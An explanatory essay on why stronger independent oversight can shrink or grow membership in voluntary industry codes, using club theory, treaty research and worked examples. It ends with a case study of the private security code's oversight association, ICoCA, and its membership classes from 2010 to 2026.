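# Membership size and enforceable oversight in voluntary industry security and safety codes

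## What do breadth and enforceable oversight mean in a voluntary code?

A voluntary code is a set of conduct rules that firms accept without being legally required to. Chemical makers, forestry companies, clothing brands and private security contractors have all adopted such codes, and AI companies have recently followed. Frontier AI developers, which train models that are among the most capable of their time, publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

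Breadth is the number of firms that adhere to a code. Enforceable oversight means that someone other than the firm checks its compliance, and that the firm faces a consequence if it fails. Some codes are just a page of principles and a list of company names, while others have auditors, staff who look into complaints, and a board that can remove a firm. The people who run codes usually want both breadth and enforceable oversight, but *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash's study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a tension in all such schemes between attracting members and upholding standards.

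"Voluntary" describes the legal position and little else. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on environmental programmes, apply the word wherever no state requires firms to join, even if customers or campaigners press them hard. That pressure varies a great deal. A retailer with a famous brand may face a public campaign if it stays out, while a firm that few people have heard of may feel nothing, and the OECD's *Private Initiatives for Corporate Responsibility* (2001) accordingly treats some initiatives as more voluntary than others. Nor is a signature always free of legal weight. Industry Canada (1998) warned that a firm which breaks a code can incur regulatory or civil liability, although the private security industry's code, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), creates no legal obligations of its own. (ICoCA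 is the Geneva association that oversees that code.)

### Who writes a code, and why firms accept it

Trade associations, which are organisations of competitors in a single industry, wrote many of the best-known codes, but few associations have one. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes. An association that enforces a code is policing the firms whose dues fund it.

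Sometimes a smaller group of firms draws up rules for its trading partners. Seven chemical manufacturers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, negotiated an inspection scheme for distributors of particularly hazardous chemicals. Governments and campaign groups also sponsor codes, and some codes belong to a body that firms share with one or both of them. The World Wildlife Fund, Unilever, the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the Malaysian Palm Oil Association helped found the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. In ICoCA, firms, governments and civil society organisations each form a voting bloc. *The Articles of Association* of ICoCA, in their original form, require two-thirds of the votes in every bloc to amend the code, so no bloc can loosen or tighten the rules alone. Potoski and Prakash explain the appeal of shared control. Outsiders fear that a sponsor will quietly weaken the rules once the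 code has a good reputation, and firms fear that it will raise its demands once leaving has become expensive.

Firms accept these rules partly because an accident at one company damages its competitors. The 1984 chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989, public opinion of all oil companies fell, and the American Petroleum Institute launched a code the following year. Nash argues that this motive is strongest where firms sell commodities to other firms, because the public cannot tell one producer from another and never sees the benefits directly. Patients, by contrast, feel the benefits of medicines directly, so the pharmaceutical industry had no plans for a code even though a 1998 study estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States.

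Customers can also motivate firms to join a code through a client requirement, which is a buyer's rule that suppliers must belong to a code or hold certification under it. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their first-tier suppliers would have to be certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. Potoski and Prakash point out that investors and customers may punish a firm for staying out of a code without rewarding it for joining.

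Industries also write codes in the hope of heading off regulation. The British advertising industry set up its own standards system to make government rules unnecessary, and the OECD reports that people regard it as quite effective. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had partly the same purpose. This motive cannot explain every code, because campaign groups that are often hostile to business have also founded some. But the industry examples suggest that the threat of law matters even when no law is passed. Guidance from the Government of Canada lists a credible threat of government action among the conditions in which codes tend to work best, along with public pressure and a small number of firms of similar size. It also warns that a code can block or delay legislation that consumers need.

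### The steps from signature to expulsion

Codes differ in how much they require beyond a signature. The usual steps can be ordered roughly from lightest to heaviest, and a code may stop at any of them or skip some.

| Step | Who checks | Who pays | What a failing firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Nobody | Nobody | Credibility, if outsiders notice |
| Self-report | The firm | The firm | Little, unless silence is itself a breach |
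| Published report | Anyone who reads it | The firm | Standing with customers and critics |
| Third-party audit | An outside assessor | Usually the firm | Money and time for repairs and a second audit |
| Certification | An independent certifying body | Usually the firm | The certificate, and contracts that depend on it |
| Monitoring | Staff of the code's governing body | The governing body, from dues and other income | Its freedom to set its own timetable for repairs |
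| Complaints procedure | The governing body, after an allegation | The governing body for the inquiry, the firm for any remedy | Its good name, and membership if it will not put things right |
| Suspension | The governing body's board | The firm, which must correct the fault | The rights of membership for a time |
| Expulsion | The board or the full membership | The firm, in lost business | Membership and everything reserved for members |

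A self-report adds information, but it comes from the company with the most reason to make itself look good, and it may stay private. ICoCA, for example, collects a written self-assessment from each member company under confidentiality arrangements. If a report is published, customers, journalists and campaigners can compare it with what they already know, though this helps only if someone checks.

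A third-party audit is an examination by an assessor who is neither the firm nor its customer. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* cites a range of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up an ISO 14001 management system and hiring an outside auditor. A company with ten facilities could spend from $250,000 to over $1 million before yearly costs.

Whoever pays for an audit often decides who sees the results. The US chemical distributors that Nash studied owned their audit reports and usually kept them from the public. When a group of 18 manufacturers paid for separate inspections of distributors' sites, they could read the reports before signing or renewing a contract.

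Certification is a formal finding by an independent body that a firm's systems meet a stated standard. According to ICoCA's *Certification* page, a private security company first obtains a certificate from an outside body that ICoCA accepts, and ICoCA then adds its own assessment. Under the original Articles, the resulting certification was valid for three years. A certificate shows that a company has suitable systems and policies, for example on training and the use of force, but not how its guards behave at a particular site.

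Monitoring is meant to provide continuing checks between audits through reports, site visits or outside information. ICoCA's *Monitoring* page lists planned visits to companies' operations and spot checks in response to complaints or known problems.

A complaints procedure lets affected people or staff allege a breach and have someone examine it. Under ICoCA's original Articles, a complainant must describe specific conduct that would violate the code and allege harm to an individual. The association's staff then point the complainant to a grievance procedure, which may be the company's own. If the complainant alleges that the company's procedure is unfair, inaccessible or ineffective, the association's staff review it, and the board can recommend corrective action by a deadline. The board may suspend or expel a company that fails to act, but it cannot order compensation.

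An expelled firm loses contracts if its clients require membership, but otherwise it may lose only the right to use a name. Keeping the expulsion private weakens the penalty further. The National Association of Chemical Distributors acknowledged that it had terminated some memberships but refused to identify the companies, so outsiders could not tell whether a former member had been expelled or had resigned.

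Oversight is enforceable only when outsiders check compliance and breaches have consequences. An audit report that only the firm sees is not enough, nor is a power to expel members if nobody looks for breaches. Potoski and Prakash take a somewhat broader view. They count disclosure of information as an enforcement tool, alongside external audits and sanctions, because they hold that a bad reputation can itself be a punishment. Disclosure works where people care about the information and can act on it.

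### Strict rules and strict checks

Stringency is how much a code's rules demand, whether or not anyone enforces them. People easily mistake demanding rules for oversight because they look serious. Responsible Care required participating US chemical manufacturers to keep reducing waste and releases, and to prioritize reduction at the source over recycling and treatment. But when their association made the code a condition of membership in 1989, it set no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew how much progress each firm had made.

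The chemical distributors, by contrast, required every member to undergo an outside audit once every three years from January 1999. The auditors checked only whether a company had the required management practices in place, not how well those practices worked. A company with deficient systems had one year to correct them and had to pay for a repeat audit. Nine companies lost their membership because they refused the on-site review. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept the audits, because their suppliers had each been auditing them under a different protocol and one common audit was less trouble.

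*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares the rules of more than 400 programmes and concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement allow firms to shirk their obligations even under stringent standards. This supports treating breadth and enforceable oversight as separate properties. The paper studies how programmes are designed, so it can identify where firms could shirk but cannot measure how many do.

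### Counting firms and counting activity

Breadth is the number of firms that join a code, whatever their size. Coverage is the share of the industry's activity or risk that those firms account for. One code can have greater breadth than another but lower coverage. Suppose an industry has 90 small firms that together carry out 20% of its activity and 10 large firms that carry out the other 80%. If only the small firms join a code, its breadth is 90 and its coverage is 20%. If only the large firms join, its breadth is 10 and its coverage is 80%. The small firms' code would look more successful judged by its membership list, even though it covers a quarter as much of the industry's activity.

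Potoski and Prakash express a programme's total effect on pollution as the number of participants multiplied by the reduction per participant. When firms differ greatly in size, it is easier to multiply the share of the industry's activity that a code covers by the percentage reduction in harm among its members. If harm is proportional to activity and each code cuts its members' harm by 10%, a code covering small firms with 20% of the activity removes 2% of the industry's harm, while one covering large firms with 80% removes 8%. The small firms would have to cut their own harm by 40% to match that.

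The assumption about harm may be wrong. If each unit of activity at a small firm carries four times the risk of a unit at a large one, the two groups account for equal shares of the industry's risk, and each code covers 50% of it. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers know what it is a share of. Even a code with high coverage may have little effect, because it may attract only firms that already behaved well and leave their behavior unchanged.

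Counts of signatories and counts of members are not directly comparable. A signatory is a firm that has declared support for a code, whether or not anyone checks its conduct. A member is a firm that has joined the body that runs the code and accepted that body's procedures. Staying on a list of signatories takes almost no effort, so a name can remain there long after the firm has lost interest or stopped trading. An open list also invites adverse selection, the tendency of an unchecked code to attract firms that want its reputation without doing what it requires. A membership roll shrinks more readily, because firms stop paying dues, let certificates lapse or fail a check. If a code had 500 signatories and only 100 of them joined its new oversight body, the other 400 would include firms that refused oversight and firms that had merged, closed or never intended to do anything. The totals alone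 would not show how many firms fell into each group.

An organization can be a member without being certified, or even taking part in the code. About a third of the members of the American textile manufacturers' association took part in its environmental code. Girl Scouts of the USA has advertised its membership in the palm oil roundtable, which caused some controversy because members do not have to be certified.

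Many codes now have tiered membership, with several classes of member that have different duties under the same code. ICoCA's *Amendment to AoA Transitional Membership* (2020) describes a 2017 change that lets security companies belong for two years while they work towards certification. The 2021 text of the code also provides for affiliates, which must report and accept monitoring but have no vote and no deadline for certification. The association's size therefore depends on which classes one counts. Participants are sometimes facilities rather than firms. ISO 14001 had 250,000 participating facilities in 2010, and a company with ten certified plants would appear ten times in that total.

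## Why would stronger oversight cost a code members?

Independent checks make membership of a code more expensive because the firm has to pay for the checks and do what it promised, which it could skip without them. But checks also make the firm's promise more believable, and customers may reward the firm for that. A code that adds oversight can therefore lose or gain members, depending on which effect is larger.

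### A reputation that members share

Potoski and Prakash base their account of voluntary programmes on the economic theory of clubs, which goes back to a 1965 article by James Buchanan. The theory deals with goods that an owner can stop people from using, but that one person can use without leaving less for others. Cinemas, toll roads and golf courses are roughly like this until they get crowded.

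In a voluntary code, the shared good is the code's reputation. Only members can use it, and one member's use takes nothing from the others. Members pay dues, but most of their cost comes from complying with the code. Much of the benefit of complying goes to non-members, such as people living downwind of a factory.

A firm could also behave well on its own and advertise it, but outsiders can rarely see inside a plant, and a firm can drop its own policy whenever it likes. A code's rules are harder for one firm to change. Many firms using one name can also make it better known than any of them could alone. Potoski and Prakash compare this to a language, which becomes more useful as more people speak it. But the gain tapers off, and if every firm in an industry belongs, buyers can no longer use membership to tell which firms are better.

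The value of a code's name depends on its rules, which set how much good a complying member does, and on its enforcement, which affects how confident outsiders should be that members comply. Suppose a buyer would pay an extra 40 for a supplier that follows the code. If she thinks only half the members follow it, membership alone is worth an extra 20 to her. An audit that raises her confidence to 90% makes membership worth 36 under the same rules.

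Peer learning and training are possible alternatives to audits for dealing with members that break the rules. Some scholars expect firms to learn good conduct from one another, and the United Nations' Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme, relies on this. Some firms, especially small ones, join because a customer insists and then lack the staff or knowledge to comply. Training is more likely than an audit to fix that sort of failure, although an audit can find it.

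A code's reputation is also different from its industry's, which all firms in the industry share whether or not they helped earn it. A trade association that wants to protect the industry's name therefore has reason to bring in every firm. A sponsor that wants to single out the best firms has reason to keep other firms out. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited membership in its now-closed National Environmental Performance Track to environmental leaders.

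### The wrong firms may join

Adverse selection gives sponsors a reason to add checks even if they want a long membership list. If nobody checks, a firm with a poor record may be more eager to sign than a firm whose customers already trust it. As more firms with poor records join, outsiders learn that members behave no better than anyone else, and membership does less for a firm's reputation. Firms that comply then have reason to leave or stop complying, because they pay to meet the code while other members get the same reputation almost free.

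Firms that join a code in bad faith are a separate problem from members that join in good faith and then cut corners. Audits can help with both, since they catch members that have slipped and discourage firms that expect to fail. So when a code adds audits and loses members, some of those departures do it no harm.

Checks can also produce the reverse pattern, with the code attracting mainly firms that already exceeded its requirements. Potoski and Prakash expect credible programmes to have a disproportionate number of such firms. Theory alone cannot settle which pattern a given code will show. Lenox and Nash found that some programmes attracted leaders and others attracted laggards.

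### The joining condition

A firm joins an audited code if the benefit of membership exceeds its compliance cost plus its audit cost:

benefit > compliance cost + audit cost

Under a code that nobody checks, a firm can sign without complying, so it only compares the benefit with the cost of signing.

Imagine 100 firms whose compliance costs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Signing a code costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5. An audited code costs 5 for the audit and brings a benefit of 30, because outsiders trust it more. If clients then refuse to buy from firms without a certificate, the benefit rises to 80. Firms that exactly break even join.

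| Code | Cost to a firm with compliance cost c | Benefit | Firms that join | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 1 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Audited | c + 5 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Audited and demanded by clients | c + 5 | 80 | 75 | 75 |

Replacing signatures with audits cuts membership by three-quarters but raises the number of firms that comply from none to 25. Client demand then triples the membership, even though the audit is no less strict. Oversight raises both the cost and the benefit of belonging, so the number of members can fall or rise.

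With these costs, the number of firms in an audited code equals the benefit minus the audit cost. A change in oversight that adds 10 to the audit cost and 20 to the benefit brings in ten more firms. But an audited code would need a benefit of 105 to keep all 100 signatories, because the last firm must spend 100 on compliance and 5 on the audit. Membership therefore normally falls when a code that required only signatures introduces audits, unless the benefit of membership is very large. The same condition applies to an industry with a hundred contractors or a handful of frontier AI developers.

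The signature code may not keep its 100 signatories anyway. If outsiders discover that none of them has changed anything, the benefit of signing could fall from 5 to below 1, and signing would no longer be worthwhile. Comparing the audited code with the signature code before any such discovery overstates how many members are lost to oversight.

#### What the audit really costs

The audit cost includes more than the auditor's fee. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spend about $1 million on average to obtain ISO 14001 certification. The health-care company Baxter and the drug maker Eli Lilly both hired extra staff to handle the standard's paperwork and management. Managers at all three certified plants where Potoski and Prakash did interviews said the paperwork costs were substantial.

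Audits can also uncover violations of the law, and a regulator may punish a firm that discloses them. Audits are therefore most expensive for the firms with the most to hide. Suppose an audit in the example exposes each firm to expected fines equal to a fifth of its compliance cost. Membership of the audited code then falls from 25 to 20, and client demand raises it to 62 instead of 75. Treating the audit as a flat fee therefore understates how strongly oversight deters the firms that most need it.

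#### Where the benefit comes from

Public approval is an unreliable source of benefit. People say they want cleaner products, but each can leave it to others to pay extra for them. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment in which telling shoppers that clothes were made under a programme to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy them, but had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores.

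Regulators can offer members a more tangible benefit, such as fewer inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined its 33/50 programme, but research that Potoski and Prakash review found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms.

Large clients have the most direct influence. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) describes how StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, responded after newspapers in the 1980s reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. StarKist worked out a dolphin-safe standard with the campaign group Earth Island and announced that it would buy only tuna that met the standard. Its two main competitors quickly adopted the same policy. Together the three companies sold 84% of the canned tuna in the United States.

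Suppliers applied one standard to everything because it was cheaper than running separate operations for customers who did not care about dolphins. Twenty years later, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined, even though they had to pay for regular inspections of canneries, docks and fishing vessels. By 2007 fishing was killing 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000. American diplomacy and legislation also helped, although Maurer thinks they had relatively little effect.

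Client demand does not always keep a code's membership broad. European supermarkets imposed strict food safety standards after the mad cow disease scandals of the 1990s, and Maurer reports that the burden drove many small farmers out of the market. Those farmers could no longer sell their produce, so they could not simply stay outside a code and carry on as before.

Clients may also wait to require certification until enough firms have it. Large retailers could commit to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, only once there was enough certified fish to avoid interruptions in supply. Suppose that clients in the 100-firm example will require certificates only when at least 40 firms hold one. The audited code then attracts only 25 firms, even though 75 would join if clients required it. A sponsor could bring membership to 40 by paying firms 26 to 40 just enough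 to break even. The payments would rise from 1 for firm 26 to 15 for firm 40, for a total of 120, and could end once clients required certification. So a small membership in a code's early years does not prove that its oversight is too strict.

### The same argument about treaties

Political scientists have had a similar debate about treaties, which states can decline to join just as firms can decline to join a code. They use "depth" to mean how much an agreement demands. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines it as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

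Downs and colleagues argue that states choose which treaties to sign, and may comply because they sign only treaties that require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties despite weak enforcement. Those scholars concluded that punishment matters little and that states should deal with violations through advice, technical help and better procedures. Downs and colleagues compare this inference to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

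In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for a set number of periods. The threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. But as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so even the threat of ending cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

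The history of oil tanker regulation fits the argument well. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ranged from three to over thirty times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Ports had similar power to a client that refuses uncertified suppliers. The new rule was probably also easier to check, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement.

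Downs and colleagues suggested that a regime might achieve more by leaving out states that would often need to break its rules, because the remaining members could then agree on deeper commitments and enforce them. They said they did not know whether states have to choose between deep commitments and a large membership.

#### When depth and participation need not conflict

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the conflict between broad membership and strict rules to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. For example, eleven countries might be ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote on a single limit by simple majority, the sixth country gets its preferred level. If only the first five belong, the third does. The smaller group chooses a stricter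 limit because the reluctant countries have no vote.

If members can accept different limits, a reluctant country can join on easier terms without weakening anyone else's duties. Gilligan gives an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.18, even though the fifth country cuts its pollution only to 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the total is 3.47, and their own combined emissions are about 1.47 instead of 0.84. Without the fifth country's cut, they get less in return for their own cuts, so they agree to smaller ones.

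The result depends on an unusual rule in Gilligan's model, under which a single refusal by an invited country blocks the treaty for that round of bargaining. The fifth country would prefer to stay out while the others cut their pollution, but it cannot refuse and still benefit from their cuts. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, which matters a good deal for voluntary codes because a firm can usually stay outside while its competitors join. The firm would miss out on the code's reputation but would still benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation.

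In other work on treaties, the trade-off between breadth and depth also depends on conditions. In the model in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), states can achieve both if they care enough about the future. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect a conflict between the two when a large and varied group first negotiates a trade agreement, but not in follow-up agreements. The model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not.

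Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several components. This objection applies to codes too. A demanding rule, an outside audit and a power to expel members may each put off different firms, so a sponsor that loses members should find out which of these measures caused the loss before dropping all three.

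Gilligan's argument suggests that a code could keep reluctant firms by giving them different duties. The Marine Stewardship Council does something like this, in that each fishery has its own plan with 80 to 100 performance goals, and the council's board decides whether to certify it. But a plan can cost a fishery up to $500,000, and Maurer reports that negotiations often become highly political. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier also find that separate treaties take more work to negotiate than a single agreement, though they can reflect differences in the cost of compliance that a single agreement ignores.

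Tiers are a less demanding compromise. LEED, a certification programme for green buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum, so applicants can choose how much to take on. A code with tiers still has to show buyers which tier each member meets. If buyers see one logo and assume that every member meets the top standard, the lightest tier brings back adverse selection.

### The firms that stay out

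In the 100-firm example, the audited code attracts the firms with the lowest compliance costs. A firm may have low costs because it already does nearly everything the code requires. Suppose each firm's compliance cost is proportional to the harm it would have to eliminate. The 25 firms that join have compliance costs totaling 325, out of 5,050 for all 100 firms, so they provide only about 6% of the improvement that full compliance would bring. With client demand, 75 firms join and provide about 56% of it.

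A code that loses members to stronger oversight may still cover most of its industry's activity. Small firms often find compliance expensive because they lack specialist staff, even if they do little harm. Large firms may have lower compliance costs relative to their size, and they may account for most of the activity. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals involved. High coverage does not guarantee that an agreement changes its members' behavior much, however. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the reductions came before states ratified the treaty.

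A useful test of a code is how much its members change compared with what they would have done without it. According to research that Potoski and Prakash review, a public rating scheme for large pulp and paper mills in India significantly improved the performance of the dirtiest mills but not of the cleanest. A code that persuades a few bad performers to join and then makes them comply may achieve more than one with more members who already perform well.

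The good performers are still useful as members, because certification can show buyers which firms to choose. If enough buyers switch, the other firms lose business and may improve. Some firms also adopt a standard's management system without paying for the audit, so the code also affects non-members. Neither effect appears in a count of members, and both are hard to measure.

### Risks that add up and risks where one failure is enough

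How much the absent firms matter also depends on the type of risk. Some risks add up across firms. Suppose 100 factories each release the same amount of a pollutant, and a code stops all releases at its members' factories. Each factory that joins removes 1% of the original total, however many have already joined. A code with 25 members would remove 25% of the pollution, which may well be worthwhile.

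For other risks, a single careless firm can harm everyone. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A code that makes 25 of the firms perfectly safe lowers that chance only to 97.9%, and one that makes 75 perfectly safe lowers it to 72.3%. The larger code removes only about a quarter of this risk, though it would remove three-quarters of a harm that adds up across firms.

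The gap is smaller when each firm is less dangerous. If every firm has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the same 75 safe members reduce the overall chance from 63% to 22%. The gap is largest when someone is looking for the weakest firm. Maurer includes makers of artificial DNA among the industries that have organized private standards, and says such standards aim, among other things, to limit the spread of biological weapons. A customer who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one willing supplier, so if 99 out of 100 refuse, the customer may be delayed but can still go to the last one.

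Breadth therefore matters more for single-failure risks, but only if the firms that sign also change their conduct. If all 100 firms sign and none changes its conduct, the chance of disaster in the first example stays at 99.4%. Stricter rules for the 75 safe members would not help either, because all the remaining risk comes from the 25 firms outside the code. A lighter set of duties for those 25 might do more. If it halved the chance of disaster at each firm, the overall chance would fall from 72% to 47%, provided someone checked that the firms were carrying out their duties.

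## What happened to membership when the private security code gained an oversight body?

By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. That month ICoCA opened as the code's oversight body, with about 135 member companies. Membership fell to 96 by January 2018. It then rose to 189 by April 2026, but that total includes companies in a lighter membership class that did not exist before 2020. ICoCA started with about four-fifths fewer members than the code had signatories, but it is hard to work out how much of that difference was due to oversight, because signing and joining were very different acts and the market for guards was changing at the same time.

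### From signing to joining

In 2007 guards working for the US company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. It took seven years for a US court to convict four of them, according to *The Private Security Industry and Human Rights* (2014), an update from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. In 2008 governments agreed on the Montreux Document, which restates what international law requires of states that deal with private security companies and lists good practices. Switzerland and several industry associations launched the code in November 2010, with 58 signatories.

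Companies had their own reasons to want oversight. *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* describes the negotiations, which its author, Buzatu, helped to run for a security research centre in Geneva. She reports that some of the loudest calls for stricter regulation came from the industry, whose reputation was suffering because violent guards seemed to go unpunished. She also doubts that the market alone would drive out bad companies. Clients may never hear about a company's past conduct, and they may disagree about what counts as bad. A company can also move its headquarters to a country with laxer rules.

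The figure of 135 founding members counts only companies, and it equals 19% of the signatories. ICoCA's *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (2013) refers to representatives from "135 private security companies, governments and human rights organizations", which could mean 135 bodies of all three kinds. The Swiss government's *Private security companies* (2013), a press release from the same day, opens with a similar phrase but then specifies that about 135 companies had decided to become founding members, and that five states and a dozen civil society organisations joined them. GardaWorld, a security company whose general counsel helped to draft the association's charter, also gives a figure of 135 industry members.

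Signatories did not become members automatically. The Swiss government explained that each of the 700 or so companies would have to formally decide to join. By joining, a company accepted certification, monitoring and a complaints procedure, none of which it had faced as a signatory. Some campaigners thought even this was too weak. War on Want, a British charity, told Inter Press Service that the code left companies to police themselves (*Watchdog Body Will Oversee Private Military Contractors*, 2013).

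The list still had 708 signatories in June 2014, so presumably few companies were joining or withdrawing by then.

### The figures from 2010 to 2026

IHRB put membership at over 140 companies in October 2014. The low figure of 96 comes from the minutes of a January 2018 board meeting (ICoCA, 2018). At the end of March 2024, there were 144 members and affiliates (ICoCA, 2024). The June board minutes and the annual report (both ICoCA, 2025) break down the 2025 membership by class. The most recent total is 189, from the board minutes for 20 April 2026 (ICoCA, 2026).

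| Date | Companies in total | Certified members | Uncertified members | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 signatories | – | – | – |
| September 2013 | 708 signatories | – | – | – |
| September 2013, ICoCA's launch | about 135 | 0 | about 135 | no such class |
| October 2014 | over 140 | 0 | over 140 | no such class |
| January 2018 | 96 | 10 | 86 | no such class |
| March 2024 | 144 | – | – | – |
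| January 2025 | about 159 | 66 | about 20 | 73 |
| June 2025 | 170 | 75 | 24 | 71 |
| November 2025 | 177 | 85 | 22 | 70 |
| April 2026 | 189 | at least 95 | – | – |

Two entries are calculated from figures ICoCA reported. In June 2025 it reported 7% growth since the start of the year, which implies about 159 companies in January. In April 2026 it reported that more than half of the 189 companies were certified, or at least 95.

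Between January 2018 and November 2025, ICoCA's total membership, including affiliates, rose from 96 to 177 companies. Of those 177, 70 were affiliates, which ICoCA monitors but does not require to obtain certification. Excluding affiliates, membership rose only from 96 to 107, which was still lower than at ICoCA's launch. The number of certified companies rose from 10 to 85 over the same period.

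Treating the total as a count of certified companies overstates their number by a factor of two. But the share of members holding a certificate rose from about one in ten in January 2018 to about four in five in November 2025, a much faster spread than the total reflects.

Recent growth has also been somewhat slower than ICoCA usually describes. Its annual report gives a rate of nearly 18% a year since 2022, but membership rose from 144 companies in March 2024 to 189 in April 2026, or about 14% a year.

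### How the rules of membership changed

ICoCA's original articles made certification by ICoCA a condition of membership, but the association did not yet have a working certification procedure. The articles therefore gave uncertified companies the rights of members provisionally until 30 September 2018, according to ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process*. ICoCA's *Minutes Q1 March 2015 Board Meeting* (2015) show that the board was already calling this arrangement "transitional membership" and that it attached conditions to some of its approvals.

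ICoCA's *2016 Q3 Sept. Board Meeting Minutes* (2016) show the board still editing the procedure three years after the launch. The board was also still revising its statements on two standards that companies could use: PSC.1, a US management standard for private security companies, and ISO 28007, which covers companies that put armed guards on ships. Companies had about two years left to obtain a certificate under rules that ICoCA had not finished writing.

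Most member companies would have missed the original certification deadline. In January 2018, 86 of the 96 had no certificate, and they would have had less than nine months to get one. To prevent this, ICoCA's general assembly had voted in 2017 for the two-year transitional class. The two years ran from 15 April 2018 or from the day a company joined, whichever was later. Transitional members had to meet benchmarks during that period, and a company that missed the final deadline would lose its membership until it obtained a certificate.

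In November 2019, members voted to postpone that deadline too, from April to December 2020 (ICoCA, *Sixth Annual General Assembly Report*, 2019). A company that had joined at the launch could therefore have belonged for more than seven years without a certificate. Later entrants would have until 31 December of their third calendar year, which gives a company that joins in January almost three years and one that joins in December little more than two. ICoCA (2024) issued a transitional certificate to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, on 30 August 2024 with an expiry date of 31 December 2026, so NEC had 28 months.

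The same assembly created the affiliate class, which opened on 1 January 2020. ICoCA intended it for companies eager to show that they complied with the code but not ready to start certification. Affiliates are not members, but they agree to follow the whole code and, according to an ICoCA factsheet (2020), pay annual dues.

| | Affiliate | Transitional member | Certified member |
|---|---|---|---|
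| Must follow the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files an annual self-assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays annual dues | Yes | Yes, at the certified rate | Yes |
| Certification | Not required | Required by the end of the third calendar year | Required throughout |
| Vote in the association | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies in all three classes promise the same conduct, so the tiers did not make the code less strict. The classes differ in how much proof a company must supply, and how soon. A transitional member passes a review of its written policies and commits to becoming certified. A certified member must hold an outside certificate to at least one standard that ICoCA recognises (ICoCA, *Enhancing Security Standards in Egypt*, 2026).

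A certified company also has to keep its outside certificate current. ICoCA recertified SGA Security, which operates in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, until September 2028 (ICoCA, 2025). That status depends on a separate certificate to ISO 18788, the international standard that grew out of PSC.1, and SGA had to renew that certificate by June 2026.

Transitional members vote on equal terms with certified ones. In January 2018 uncertified companies held nine in ten of the industry's votes, and in 2019 the assembly gave them more time to become certified. Governments and civil society organisations also vote, so these companies did not decide alone. Still, giving full votes to companies that have not met a code's central requirement gives them a say in when they must meet it. Affiliates have no vote, which avoids this problem. By November 2025 certified companies held 85 of the industry's 107 votes,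 so a further postponement would now need support from companies that have already paid for their certificates.

### Why so many companies stayed out or left

In 2013, 708 companies had signed the code, and 135 of them (19%) joined the association as founding members. An unknown number of the signatories were inactive. If half were no longer active or interested, the founding members made up 38% of the rest.

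The founding members also faced little actual oversight in 2013. They agreed to future oversight and could keep their rights for five years without a certificate. The first drop in membership therefore shows how many companies were willing to pay dues and promise to submit to checks. An association that required a certificate from the first day would surely have started with far fewer than 135 members.

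The later fall, from over 140 companies to 96, was different because those companies had already agreed to oversight. At least 45 of them left, and probably more, since new members were joining during the same period. None could have lost its membership solely for lack of a certificate, because provisional rights lasted until September 2018. Some may have left because they did not expect to get a certificate by then.

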